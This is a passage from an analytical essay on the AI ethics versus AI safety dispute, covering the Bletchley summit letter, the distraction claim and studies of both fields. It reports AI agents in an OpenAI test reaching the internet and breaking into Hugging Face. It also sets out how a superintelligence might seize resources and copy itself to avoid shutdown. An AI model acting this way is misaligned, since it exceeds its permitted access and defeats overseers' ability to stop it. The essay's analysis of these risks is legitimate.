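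But stopping them would probably not have taken a breakthrough, as Khlaaf pointed out. Following the old rule of giving each system only the access it needs would have closed their route to the internet. Defences outside the AI company also helped to some extent, since Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI connected it with its own test. So Narayanan and Kapoor were largely right about which controls exist, but too confident that a company with every commercial reason to use them would do so, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

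## The 2023 Bletchley summit and the claim that existential risk distracts

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, gathered governments and AI companies for an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals told him in an open letter that he had chosen the wrong dangers to talk about. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who dispute a forecast, the signatories mostly objected to the summit's agenda and guest list. Their complaint relied on the distraction claim, that talk of existential risk draws attention, money or law-making away from present-day harms. This is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it.

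### The open letter to Rishi Sunak

Three British organisations coordinated the letter. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) represents 48 unions with 5.5 million members, Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and Open Rights Group campaigns for privacy and free speech online. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists other signatories, including the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International, Liberty, Access Now, the Open Data Institute, Mozilla and AI Now.

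They called the summit a "closed door event" that focused too much on speculation about "remote" existential risks from systems whose makers also wanted to shape the rules. The harms they listed included workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers judged by their postcode, police using discredited software to predict crime, and artists and small firms losing out to a handful of technology companies. They wanted the communities most exposed to such harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and afterwards. They didn't ask for a particular law or sum of money.

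"Remote" can mean unlikely or far off. If the signatories meant unlikely, they gave no reasons for thinking the risk was small. If they meant far off, they still needed to show that the work could wait. They also argued, in the text published by the TUC, that dealing with today's harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Some safety researchers agreed. Earlier that year, Brauner and Chan had argued in the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that tackling current problems could help prevent extinction threats. So the letter combined an objection about priorities with a political one, and its signatories did not dispute any of the five premises.

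The critics were largely right about the agenda. Of the summit's four round-table discussions about risks, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. Jobs were missing from the formal programme, as the Institute for the Future of Work complained in *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023). According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), 34 of the 40 industry and related organisations on the guest list were technology companies.

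The government replied that its focus was not meant to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, and that existing international work and each country's own institutions were better placed to deal with them. This was a reasonable defence of a summit with a narrow subject, but it holds only if domestic institutions do their part, and there were grounds for doubt. In *UK Artificial Intelligence Summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Damini Satija of Amnesty International pointed out that Sunak had spent the previous week promoting AI as a way to catch benefit fraudsters. Software of that kind wrongly accused thousands of people in Michigan. Sunak's enthusiasm for it is a good reason to watch his government closely, though it is hard to see how fear of extinction could have caused it.

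Some critics did attend the summit. AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League signed CDT's *Civil Society Communique* (2023), a statement separate from the summit's own. The signatories described themselves as "a limited few" and warned that treating a narrow section of the industry as the main experts on AI risk would concentrate power further.

### Which signatories had foundation money

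Two of the three organisers received money connected with Pierre and Pam Omidyar. According to *Growing Data Governance Communities*, by Connected by Data, Omidyar Network supported the organisation from May 2023 to October 2024 to build links between people working on collective control of data. Luminate's *Open Rights Group* records $50,000 to that group for a ten-month project in 2023. Luminate is a separate foundation, but APC, a network of digital rights groups, describes it as built on a decade of work at Omidyar Network.

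Neither grant was for the letter, but the Omidyar Network grant did cover a series of discussions called Connected Conversations. According to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2023–24*, the organisation held a private discussion in the series on "AI Safety narratives" before the summit, meant to give civil-society groups a common understanding and purpose. Foundation money may therefore have paid for a meeting where some of these groups worked out how to respond to talk of extinction. That is a closer link than a general grant to an organisation whose staff later write an essay, but a much weaker one than a foundation choosing the argument.

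Among the other signatories, AI Now and Access Now had received grants from the 2017 Ethics and Governance fund, and Ford and MacArthur had also supported AI Now. Luminate's *The ODI secures $2.5m from Omidyar Network* describes a grant to the Open Data Institute, which later announced more Omidyar Network money for its new strategy. Mozilla is itself a funder. Ford gave Connected by Data $215,000 to help public sector workers influence how their employers use AI, but only in July 2025 (Ford Foundation, *Connected By Data LTD*, 2025), so that grant can't explain a letter from 2023.

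The unions are the most interesting signatories here because they share the grantees' emphasis on power and present-day harms but are funded mainly by their members' subscriptions. A union whose members lose their jobs to an algorithm can see the harm without a foundation's help. Kate Bell of the TUC objected, as a Ford or MacArthur grantee might have, that only "tech bros and politicians" were getting to shape AI's future. The unions wrote the letter with grantees, so their view wasn't wholly independent, but it is some evidence that people reach this position without foundation money.

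The distraction claim was in circulation well before the summit. Kate Crawford, one of AI Now's founders, and the lawyer Ryan Calo worried in *Nature* in 2016 that misplaced fears about AI could divert resources, a year before AI Now's first recorded grant from these foundations. The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also thought that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from more pressing issues.

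### The Nature editorial

The claim received its most prestigious backing in June 2023, when Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race, attracts investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. They called warnings of extinction "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand.

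In his reply, *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible accident would be, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. He compares the editors with the managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Seven people died in the accident. The managers had aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers put it at around 1 in 100.

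Price suggests the risk of commercial flying, about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit for AI. Carlsmith's original 5 per cent is 500,000 times higher. The comparison is too strict, because there are about 100,000 flights a day but people would build the first superintelligence only once, and most people accept more risk from something they do once. But even if the limit were 1,000 times looser, at 1 in 10,000, 5 per cent would still be 500 times too high.

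This is a good answer to the editors' dismissiveness. To set the risk aside, they needed to be nearly certain that it was tiny, and Price reasonably doubts that a journal's editors could be that certain. But his argument doesn't answer the distraction claim, because a risk can be well worth studying and still take up time that officials would have spent on benefit software. Price admits that time and money are limited, and recommends that one community work on both kinds of risk together. He also notes that decisions made now can restrict people's later choices, so the two kinds of work are harder to separate than the editors assumed.

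### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues tried to turn the editorial and similar pieces into a testable argument. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects, and anything with these effects distracts people from present-day harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract people.

| Alleged effect of talk about existential risk | Part of the reply by Swoboda and colleagues | Question still open |
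|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Whether the warnings added anything to that |
| Executives dominate policy discussions and ask to regulate themselves | Executives dominate policy in many industries, and usually play risks down | Whether they would have had as much influence at a summit about bias |
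| Companies steer public discussion towards future risks | Google's chief executive called his company's biased AI images "unacceptable" and withdrew the feature | What companies tell officials in private |
| Politicians aim laws at future systems | California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | How much time the vetoed bill took up |

They also deny that the effects show distraction, because attention isn't necessarily fixed. A bill on advanced AI may lead legislators to ask about benefit software too. They accept that there could be some trade-offs. Cleaning biased and abusive material out of training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction, so a developer who cared only about extinction might skip it.

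They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", which is fair as a comment on the people making it. The Nature editors, Amnesty and the summit letter's signatories asserted that existential risk takes attention from other things, but offered little evidence. This does not show that no distraction occurs. Most of the counter-evidence consists of single examples, and some could support the other side. For example, a bill may occupy a legislature for months and take time from present-day harms, whether or not the governor signs it.

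The four effects also leave out the simplest way distraction could happen. Blake Richards and three colleagues argued in the magazine Noema that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. This can occur without hype, lobbying or bad faith. A minister who reads about extinction in every newspaper will ask her officials about it. But attention to AI's future could instead displace attention to pensions or railways, and increase attention to present-day AI.

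Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, worked at the Future of Life Institute. His job matters mainly for the choice of examples, because an author who campaigned on present-day harms might have picked different ones.

### Human frailty and checkpoints

The same paper reconstructs two other popular arguments. The argument from human frailty is that AI threatens humanity only in combination with ordinary human failings, such as carelessness, greed and trust in advertising. Since people already have good reasons to correct those failings, the argument goes, they needn't devote many resources to studying AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues mainly reply that the conclusion doesn't follow, because finding out which failings matter may require studying takeovers. They add that if every disaster counts as human failure, the argument is true but useless. The break-in at Hugging Face fits both sides,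 since managers overlooked warning signs, a familiar human failing, but explaining what the agents had done took investigators who specialise in loss of control of AI.

The checkpoints argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. They could decline to build it, keep it dependent on them for electricity and chips, refuse it access to weapons, or switch it off. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". The main reply is that a superintelligence, which by definition outperforms people at nearly everything, would get its own money, break into the systems it needed and copy itself before anyone could switch it off. Stopping it beforehand would require people to recognise the danger and cooperate, and no laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023.

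That reply is a little too easy, because an opponent who is better at everything wins by definition. The more interesting case is a system that is better at only some things. OpenAI did stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, though late. The checkpoints argument is persuasive for systems of that kind but gets weaker as they improve. How quickly it weakens depends on the first and fourth premises, and on that question, at least, the critics are arguing about the right thing.

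### What frightening headlines do to public concern

The best direct test of the distraction claim comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people:

- Study 1 had 3,000 American participants and began on 1 February 2024.
- Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons and began on 21 May 2024.
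- Study 3 had 4,800 Americans and began on 13 June 2024.

The researchers recruited all participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. Nobody could take part twice.

Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short introductions, one group about catastrophic risks from AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A fourth group saw none. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

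Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

The table shows the effect of reading headlines about existential risk, compared with reading no headlines. The figures in brackets are p-values, the chance of seeing a difference at least this big if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, three or four of those would pass by luck alone (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so the table uses their p-values adjusted for the number of hypotheses.

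| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (0.00) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (0.00) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
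| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Frightening headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven results testing the distraction claim show increased concern about immediate harms, though most of these effects are too small to distinguish from zero. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

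The exception is the −0.42 in Study 2. People who had just read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, which is what the distraction claim predicts. Study 3 was larger and did not replicate this result. Its estimate was +0.11, and a fall of 0.42 is well outside its margin of error, which runs from about −0.18 to +0.40. But unlike Study 2, Study 3 had no British participants, and everyone rated a whole set of statements about each kind of risk instead of one picked at random. Hoes and Gilardi call the results on impact mixed, which is a better description than their title. The University of Zurich quoted Hoes as saying, with appropriate caution, that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present problems.

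Oddly, participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms and of benefits. Someone who gives human extinction and biased software the same rating either isn't imagining extinction or is already near the top of the scale for both. Either way, the question may be too crude to detect much of a change.

The method also makes distraction hard to detect. Participants answered direct questions about immediate harms, which would bring those harms to mind even for people who had been distracted from them. By 2024 the group that saw no headlines had already lived through a year of news about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, not of the whole public debate.

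### Agendas, budgets and laws

Most critics who say existential risk distracts are concerned about officials' time being diverted from other work, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could not detect. Suppose six of a ministry's eight AI officials spend three months preparing a summit, and guidance for councils on auditing benefit software comes out half a year late. Public concern about unfair software might be the same in polls taken before and after.

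Swoboda and colleagues take their evidence about these channels from a survey of indicators that Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, posted on his blog in December 2023. Grunewald described himself as closer to the people who worry about existential risk, and called each of his five kinds of evidence weak.

Google searches for most of the critics and their organisations were as high after the spring of 2023, when warnings of extinction filled the news, as before. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by one standard deviation and searches for "algorithmic bias" by half of one. But ChatGPT had made people curious about everything to do with AI, so interest might have risen even more without the warnings. Grunewald tried to estimate the effect of the warnings with a simple statistical model. Interest in existential risk appeared to lower searches for copyright by 0.3 standard deviations and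 for AI ethics by 0.1, and to raise searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that nothing else moved these searches together, which is unlikely, so a small distraction and a small boost are both still possible.

The summit letter is a better example of a boost. Connected by Data said that it "took advantage of global attention on AI governance" to spread its message, and counted more than 50 media appearances in a week. It also brought 11 randomly chosen members of the public to events held alongside the summit, where they questioned experts and wrote recommendations. In this case, the talk of existential risk created the audience for the complaint about it. The attention went to campaigners rather than to people wrongly refused a loan, but such people usually get heard through campaigners.

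Funding for AI ethics groups also grew, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that existential risk distracts from present-day harms. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after that spring's warnings about existential risk, it gave $1.33 million over three years, about $443,000 a year. Ford's grants to DAIR grew too, and ten foundations made their $200 million announcement in the week of the summit. However, these foundations had already chosen to work on present-day harms, so they were the funders least likely to be distracted. Donors to AI safety probably did not take money away from AI ethics either. Without concern about existential risk from AI, Open Philanthropy would probably have given more to global health or pandemic prevention. The evidence does not cover public money or officials' time, which neither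 Swoboda and colleagues nor Grunewald measured.

The agenda of the international summits changed after Bletchley. The Seoul summit in May 2024 was still about safety. On the eve of it, 25 leading AI scientists complained that governments had done too little about AI risks since Bletchley, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). Even if Bletchley took attention away from present-day harms, the people worried about extreme risks did not think they had gained much from it. The 2025 summit in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and India's in 2026 was the AI Impact Summit. Connected by Data, which had criticized the 2023 summit as closed-door, worked to strengthen civil society's voice in Paris (*Annual Report 2024–25*) and helped run a research symposium alongside the Indian summit (*Annual Report 2025–26*).

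The summits' titles are weak evidence, since a summit about "impact" may be mostly about investment. Still, they count against the fear that existential risk would dominate the agenda, because it was the top priority at two summits at most. If present-day harms still get too little attention at these summits, the cause must now be something else.

Distraction would do the most damage in law-making, but it is hard to find there in 2023. President Biden's executive order, announced just before Bletchley, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that October that giving priority to hypothetical harms shifts "legislative attention" away from existing ones, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes,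 workers' rights, privacy and election interference, though bills are easy to introduce. In Britain, a network of more than 40 organisations convened by Connected by Data campaigned against a government bill that they thought would weaken data protection, and the bill fell before the 2024 election.

California comes close to a natural test, because its legislature has dealt with both kinds of law. In 2024 the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, objecting that it could burden the state's companies and that it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. AI Now could have made the second objection. Newsom signed laws on deepfakes in the same month, and the state later passed SB 53, its law on advanced AI. The effort spent on the failed bill therefore did not stop the state from making laws of either kind.

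The strongest candidate for real distraction is Obernolte and Trahan's 2026 bill, which offers federal auditing in exchange for a three-year ban on some state laws. If the critics of the ban are right, a legislator who accepted this trade because she feared extinction would be giving up some protection for children, even if public opinion had not changed and hype played no part. But the companies' allies wanted to stop state laws anyway. The ten-year ban that Kak opposed in 2025 would have blocked laws of both kinds. Fear of extinction did not create the pressure for such a ban, though it may have made some people more willing to accept one.

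Even proof that existential risk distracts governments would not settle whether the distraction is a mistake. An ambulance crew should leave a patient with a sprained ankle to attend a cardiac arrest. The signatories of the Bletchley letter thought governments were neglecting the more serious problem. Whether they were right depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which the letter left open.

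## How often the two fields answer each other in print

The summit letter, the TESCREAL paper and "AI as Normal Technology" are well known, but they are a poor guide to what most researchers write, because work that joins an argument is more likely to become well known. Three recent studies counted thousands of ordinary research papers. In the one that looked directly for argument between AI ethics and AI safety, fewer than one paper in 100 attacked the other field's position.

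### Two scores for every paper

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything published since 2018 at the field's two main conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took the 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the work of 35 laboratories and institutes and some individual researchers. The safety papers include preprints, which may never have been peer reviewed.

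GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. The engagement scale measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions. A paper gets a 2 for naming the other field in passing, but the discussion must be a major part of the paper to get a 3. The integration scale measures how far a paper brings both fields' concerns into one framework. A paper gets a 3 for showing that one problem belongs to both ethics and safety, and a 4 for building something that serves both fields, such as a joint method.

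Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which gives four combinations. The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages, and the table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% (1,691) | 94.8% (1,682) |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% (26) | 0.34% (6) |
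| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% (24) | 2.71% (48) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% (21) | 2.14% (38) |

"Compartmentalised coexistence" is the least obvious of these. In one example, researchers consulted the public on how a language model should behave and used the answers to train it. They combined a concern of AI ethics with a method from AI safety, but did not discuss why the two fields disagree.

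### Silence on both sides

Overall, 95.4 per cent of the papers fall under disengagement. Three quarters of the ethics papers never refer to AI safety, and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to AI ethics. Most of the remaining papers mention the other field without discussing it.

The two fields engage closely with each other at similar rates. The two high-engagement rows together contain 47 ethics papers (2.7 per cent) and 44 safety papers (2.5 per cent). However, 26 of the ethics papers are confrontational, compared with 6 of the safety papers.

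Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores cannot show whether researchers refused. A researcher who tests a bank's credit software has little reason to discuss loss of control, and many of the safety papers are just as narrow, dealing with subjects such as errors in training data. The study does not measure how often researchers in other neighbouring fields discuss one another's positions, so a rate of 95.4 per cent may be normal.

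### How far to trust the scores

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored a set of 272 papers, consisting of the 172 that the model had first placed outside disengagement and 100 drawn at random from the rest. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two scorers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Kappa is stricter than a simple percentage because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. Suppose two readers each label about 90 of 100 papers "disengaged". If they labelled at random at that rate, they would agree on about 82 papers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they actually agree on 91, kappa is about (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

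The human and model scores initially had a mediocre kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then went back to the papers they had scored differently from the model, read the model's reasons, and changed their own scores where they found those reasons justified. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of this is real improvement, because the model had to support its scores with quotations, which may have included evidence that a tired reader missed. But the higher figures also partly reflect how persuasive the model's reasons were, so the initial figures are a better guide to how closely two independent scorers would agree.

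The check also covered only a small share of the disengaged papers, which make up most of the total. Even if all 100 of the randomly drawn papers were classified correctly, up to 3 per cent of the disengaged papers could still be misplaced, since a sample of 100 would miss errors at that rate about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That is about 100 papers, which would raise the number outside disengagement from 163 to roughly 260. Disengagement would still account for more than 92 per cent of the papers.

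Some of the scores also look generous. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's example of ethics researchers rejecting the safety field's framing is "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" by Raji and colleagues, which gives loss of control a single paragraph. One paragraph hardly seems like a major thread. If other papers in the group are like this one, well under 32 researchers argued against the other field at any length.

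### What the confrontational papers are about

None of the 32 confrontational papers deals with technical robustness, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged ones. Technical robustness means methods that keep a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or when someone is trying to trick it. It bears on the second premise of the existential-risk argument, that developers cannot reliably give systems the goals they intend. Robustness researchers study failures like that of the agent in the coin experiment, which went wrong when the coin was somewhere it had never been in training.

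None of the 59 bridging papers was categorized under robustness either, so hostility doesn't explain its absence from the confrontational papers. One of the two researchers assigned the categories from titles and abstracts alone, with at most three per paper, and would have missed any discussion of robustness later in a paper. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, later read the full texts and found that 15 of the 32 confrontational papers discussed technical safety interventions of some kind.

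The same reading of the full texts roughly shows which parts of the existential-risk argument the papers discuss. The last column gives approximate matches to the five premises, but a researcher may discuss a subject without disputing the premise.

| Subject discussed | Confrontational papers (of 32) | Bridging papers (of 59) | Nearest part of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims about AI capabilities and safety | 10 | 6 | First premise |
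| Mismatch between human values and AI systems | 12 | 20 | Second premise |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 2 | 4 | Third premise |
| Human oversight and decision authority | 4 | 12 | Fourth premise |
| Catastrophic and existential risks | 5 | 9 | Fifth premise |
| Concentration of power | 6 | 9 | None (political objection) |
| Bias and discrimination | 9 | 16 | None (priority objection) |

The clearest contrast is in the first row, where nearly a third of the confrontational papers discuss misleading claims about AI, compared with a tenth of the bridging papers. This matches Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's impression that much of the confrontation was about how capable AI can be. Some of the confrontation came from the safety side, where one researcher argued that the claim that language models cannot hold beliefs is based on a mistake.

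Hardly anyone in either group discussed power-seeking. Critics looking for a weak point might be expected to start with this premise, because it relies the most on reasoning and the least on observation.

Open disagreement is rare even among the 163 papers not classed as disengaged. The model recorded 1,254 positions that these papers take on particular risks and remedies, and classed 889 as endorsements and 330 as qualified acceptance. Only 17 contested a risk or remedy outright, fewer than the public quarrel would lead a reader to expect. Nobody checked this step against human judgement, and academics often disagree politely, so some of the 330 may be objections.

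### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in the two fields. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for words typical of each field, used a language model to discard false matches, and kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of co-author links were between people in the same field.

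By Roytburg and Miller's figures, about 47 of every 100 co-authorship links joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 crossed between the fields. If people in two groups of these sizes had chosen co-authors at random, about 50 links would have crossed. Much of the crossing also depends on a few people. Removing the 400 best-connected authors from the map raised the share of links within one field to 90.7 per cent.

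The separation is real, but 83.1 per cent probably exaggerates it. The breakdown assumes two groups, but Roytburg and Miller classed 2,328 of the 4,564 researchers as mixed because their papers used words from both lists. They must have either left out the mixed researchers' links or assigned each of these researchers to one side. If they left the links out, the figure describes only the half of the researchers least likely to have links across the two fields.

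A co-authorship map also doesn't show who argues with whom. Two economists could dispute each other's work in print for 20 years without being linked on it, and frequent co-authors may never discuss their differences. Opponents sometimes write together, as Narayanan and Kapoor did with the AI 2027 team, but the map leaves out their joint statement because it appeared in a magazine.

Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because a citation tells us little about how the reader received the work. That was sensible for a study of collaboration, but someone studying argument would need the citations and the sentences around them.

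They suggest two reasons for the gap. One is the distraction claim, and the other is a complaint from the engineering side that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" seldom specify what to change in a model. Both are plausible, but a map of co-authors doesn't show why two people have not worked together, and most pairs of researchers have never met.

### What counts as safety

In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro sorted 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Oduro works at Data & Society, a MacArthur grantee. Silva did most of her work on a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics.

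Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Ethics research grew from 318 papers to 1,213, and its share stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent. A field that was losing its researchers to AI safety would probably not nearly quadruple its output, so these figures are some evidence against the distraction claim. Ethics might have grown faster without the competition, though, and by 2025 its share at the general machine-learning and language conferences had fallen to 4.2 per cent.

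Silva and Oduro were mainly interested in race. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention it, six of them only as a label in a data set, and none mentions Black communities.

Much of this follows from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. They told the language model to file research on social bias in chatbots under ethics, unless the paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They admit that the resulting split is "partly true by construction" and offer other measures that they say do not depend on the labels. One of these, the count of eight, does depend on them, because it covers only papers already labeled as safety. A more convincing measure is that only three of the 254 papers that focus on race, whichever label they received, describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

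Silva and Oduro object to the scope of the word "safety". They argue that whether a harm is called a "catastrophe" or a mere "bias" depends on who suffers and has little to do with severity. They point out that companies' safety frameworks mostly set triggers for weapons, hacking and loss of control. NVIDIA's is an exception because it also covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee. Any company could adopt that rule without changing its estimate of the chance of extinction.

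Silva and Oduro could be right about everything they say on scope, and all five premises of the existential-risk argument could still be true. If a town's fire brigade answers calls only from the richer half of the town, the other residents are right to complain and the brigade should change its rules, but their complaint is no reason to think that the fires in the richer half are imaginary.

Some of the research they discuss supports the argument's second premise. Several teams found that filters and training methods meant to stop abusive language worked against speakers of African American English. As in the coin experiment, the system learned something close to what the developers wanted, but not the same. A safety researcher could rightly cite these studies as evidence for the premise, and an ethics researcher could rightly cite them as evidence of discrimination, but almost everyone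 who publishes such work describes it only as evidence of discrimination.

Their count also shows that few of the safety field's own conference papers address the dangers that made the field famous. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Critics who looked in these papers for a detailed version of the existential-risk argument would have found very little to answer.

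All these numbers depend on how each team defines "safety". Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers. The labels matched for 81 per cent of the papers Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but for only 27 per cent of those they had called safety. Roytburg and Miller use a broader definition that includes robustness and uncertainty, while Silva and Oduro keep mainly to advanced systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by source, so their study counts a safety paper presented at AIES as ethics.

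### Where the argument happens

In a 2024 First Monday paper, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the people in AI safety instead of counting papers. As Silva and Oduro summarize the work, Ahmed's team describes AI safety as an "epistemic community" that grew up mainly outside universities. Its members share methods and a commitment to preventing long-term and catastrophic risks, and their funding sources overlap. The team also observes that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it.

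This may explain some of the silence, since people with their own forums, funders and vocabulary can go a long time without needing to persuade anyone else. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that hardly anyone has studied AI ethics in the same way. Someone who did would very likely find shared funders there too, since MacArthur and Humanity AI have both funded AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society.

The three counts also miss most of the dispute, because it has taken place outside the publications they cover. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the TESCREAL paper as an example of confrontation, but their 3,555 papers cannot include it, because it appeared in First Monday and they took ethics papers only from FAccT and AIES. Their sample also cannot include *The AI Con*, the Nature editorial, AI Now's reports or the letter to Sunak. "Stochastic Parrots" qualifies because it appeared at FAccT, but it does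 not discuss the existential-risk argument, so it presumably counts as disengaged.

The safety side has the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their data may miss fast-moving debate on social media and on influential forums such as LessWrong, where safety researchers do much of their arguing. The other two studies leave out preprints. Conference papers may therefore be a poor measure of how often the two fields argue.

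### Linking arguments to grants

None of the three counts records who paid for the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list as an open question how far particular sources of money encourage confrontation rather than bridging. They think funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main drivers of confrontation, but they did not test this. Gyevnár's own funding came partly from British public research money. Kasirzadeh had a grant from Schmidt Sciences and also works at Google DeepMind.

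Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their annotated list of papers, and many researchers name their funders at the end of a paper. Someone could make a start in a week by going through the 32 confrontational and 59 bridging papers and noting who funded each.

Comparing how often critics with and without foundation money dispute a technical premise would be interesting but almost certainly inconclusive. If 30 per cent of critics without foundation money did so, and only 15 per cent of critics with it, researchers would need about 120 critics in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a difference that large. Ten essays by one author would count as one critic.

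A proper study would include texts of every kind, such as books, opinion pieces, reports and forum posts. Two readers who had not been told who wrote each text would separately sort it by its objection, whether to a particular technical premise or to the argument's priorities, politics, origins or estimates. Hiding the names would work imperfectly, since anyone in the field would recognise who wrote a page about stochastic parrots. The researchers should publish how often the two readers agreed before they compared notes.

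The money is harder to trace, because general support isn't tied to any particular essay, and a search under a grantee's name can miss money that went through a fiscal sponsor. The most practical measure is whether the author or the author's employer received anything from a given funder in, say, the previous three years. The study should apply the same measure to Open Philanthropy and the AI companies, because a safety researcher's grant could affect which premises she leaves unexamined.

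Nearly everybody's writing about AI changed in 2023, so the researchers would need to compare grant recipients with similar people who had no grants over the same years, as well as comparing what recipients wrote before and after their first grant. The best comparison group is applicants who narrowly missed out. If they went on to make the same objections as the successful applicants, the foundations had probably chosen people who already held those views. If the two groups wrote alike before the decision and differently after it, the money probably influenced what the recipients wrote.

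Humanity AI's open call will soon produce such a group, but it excludes projects that are mainly research, so few of the applicants are likely to write about extinction. The foundations' older files would be more useful, but the foundations don't publish the names of the people they turned down, so the study could not begin without their help.
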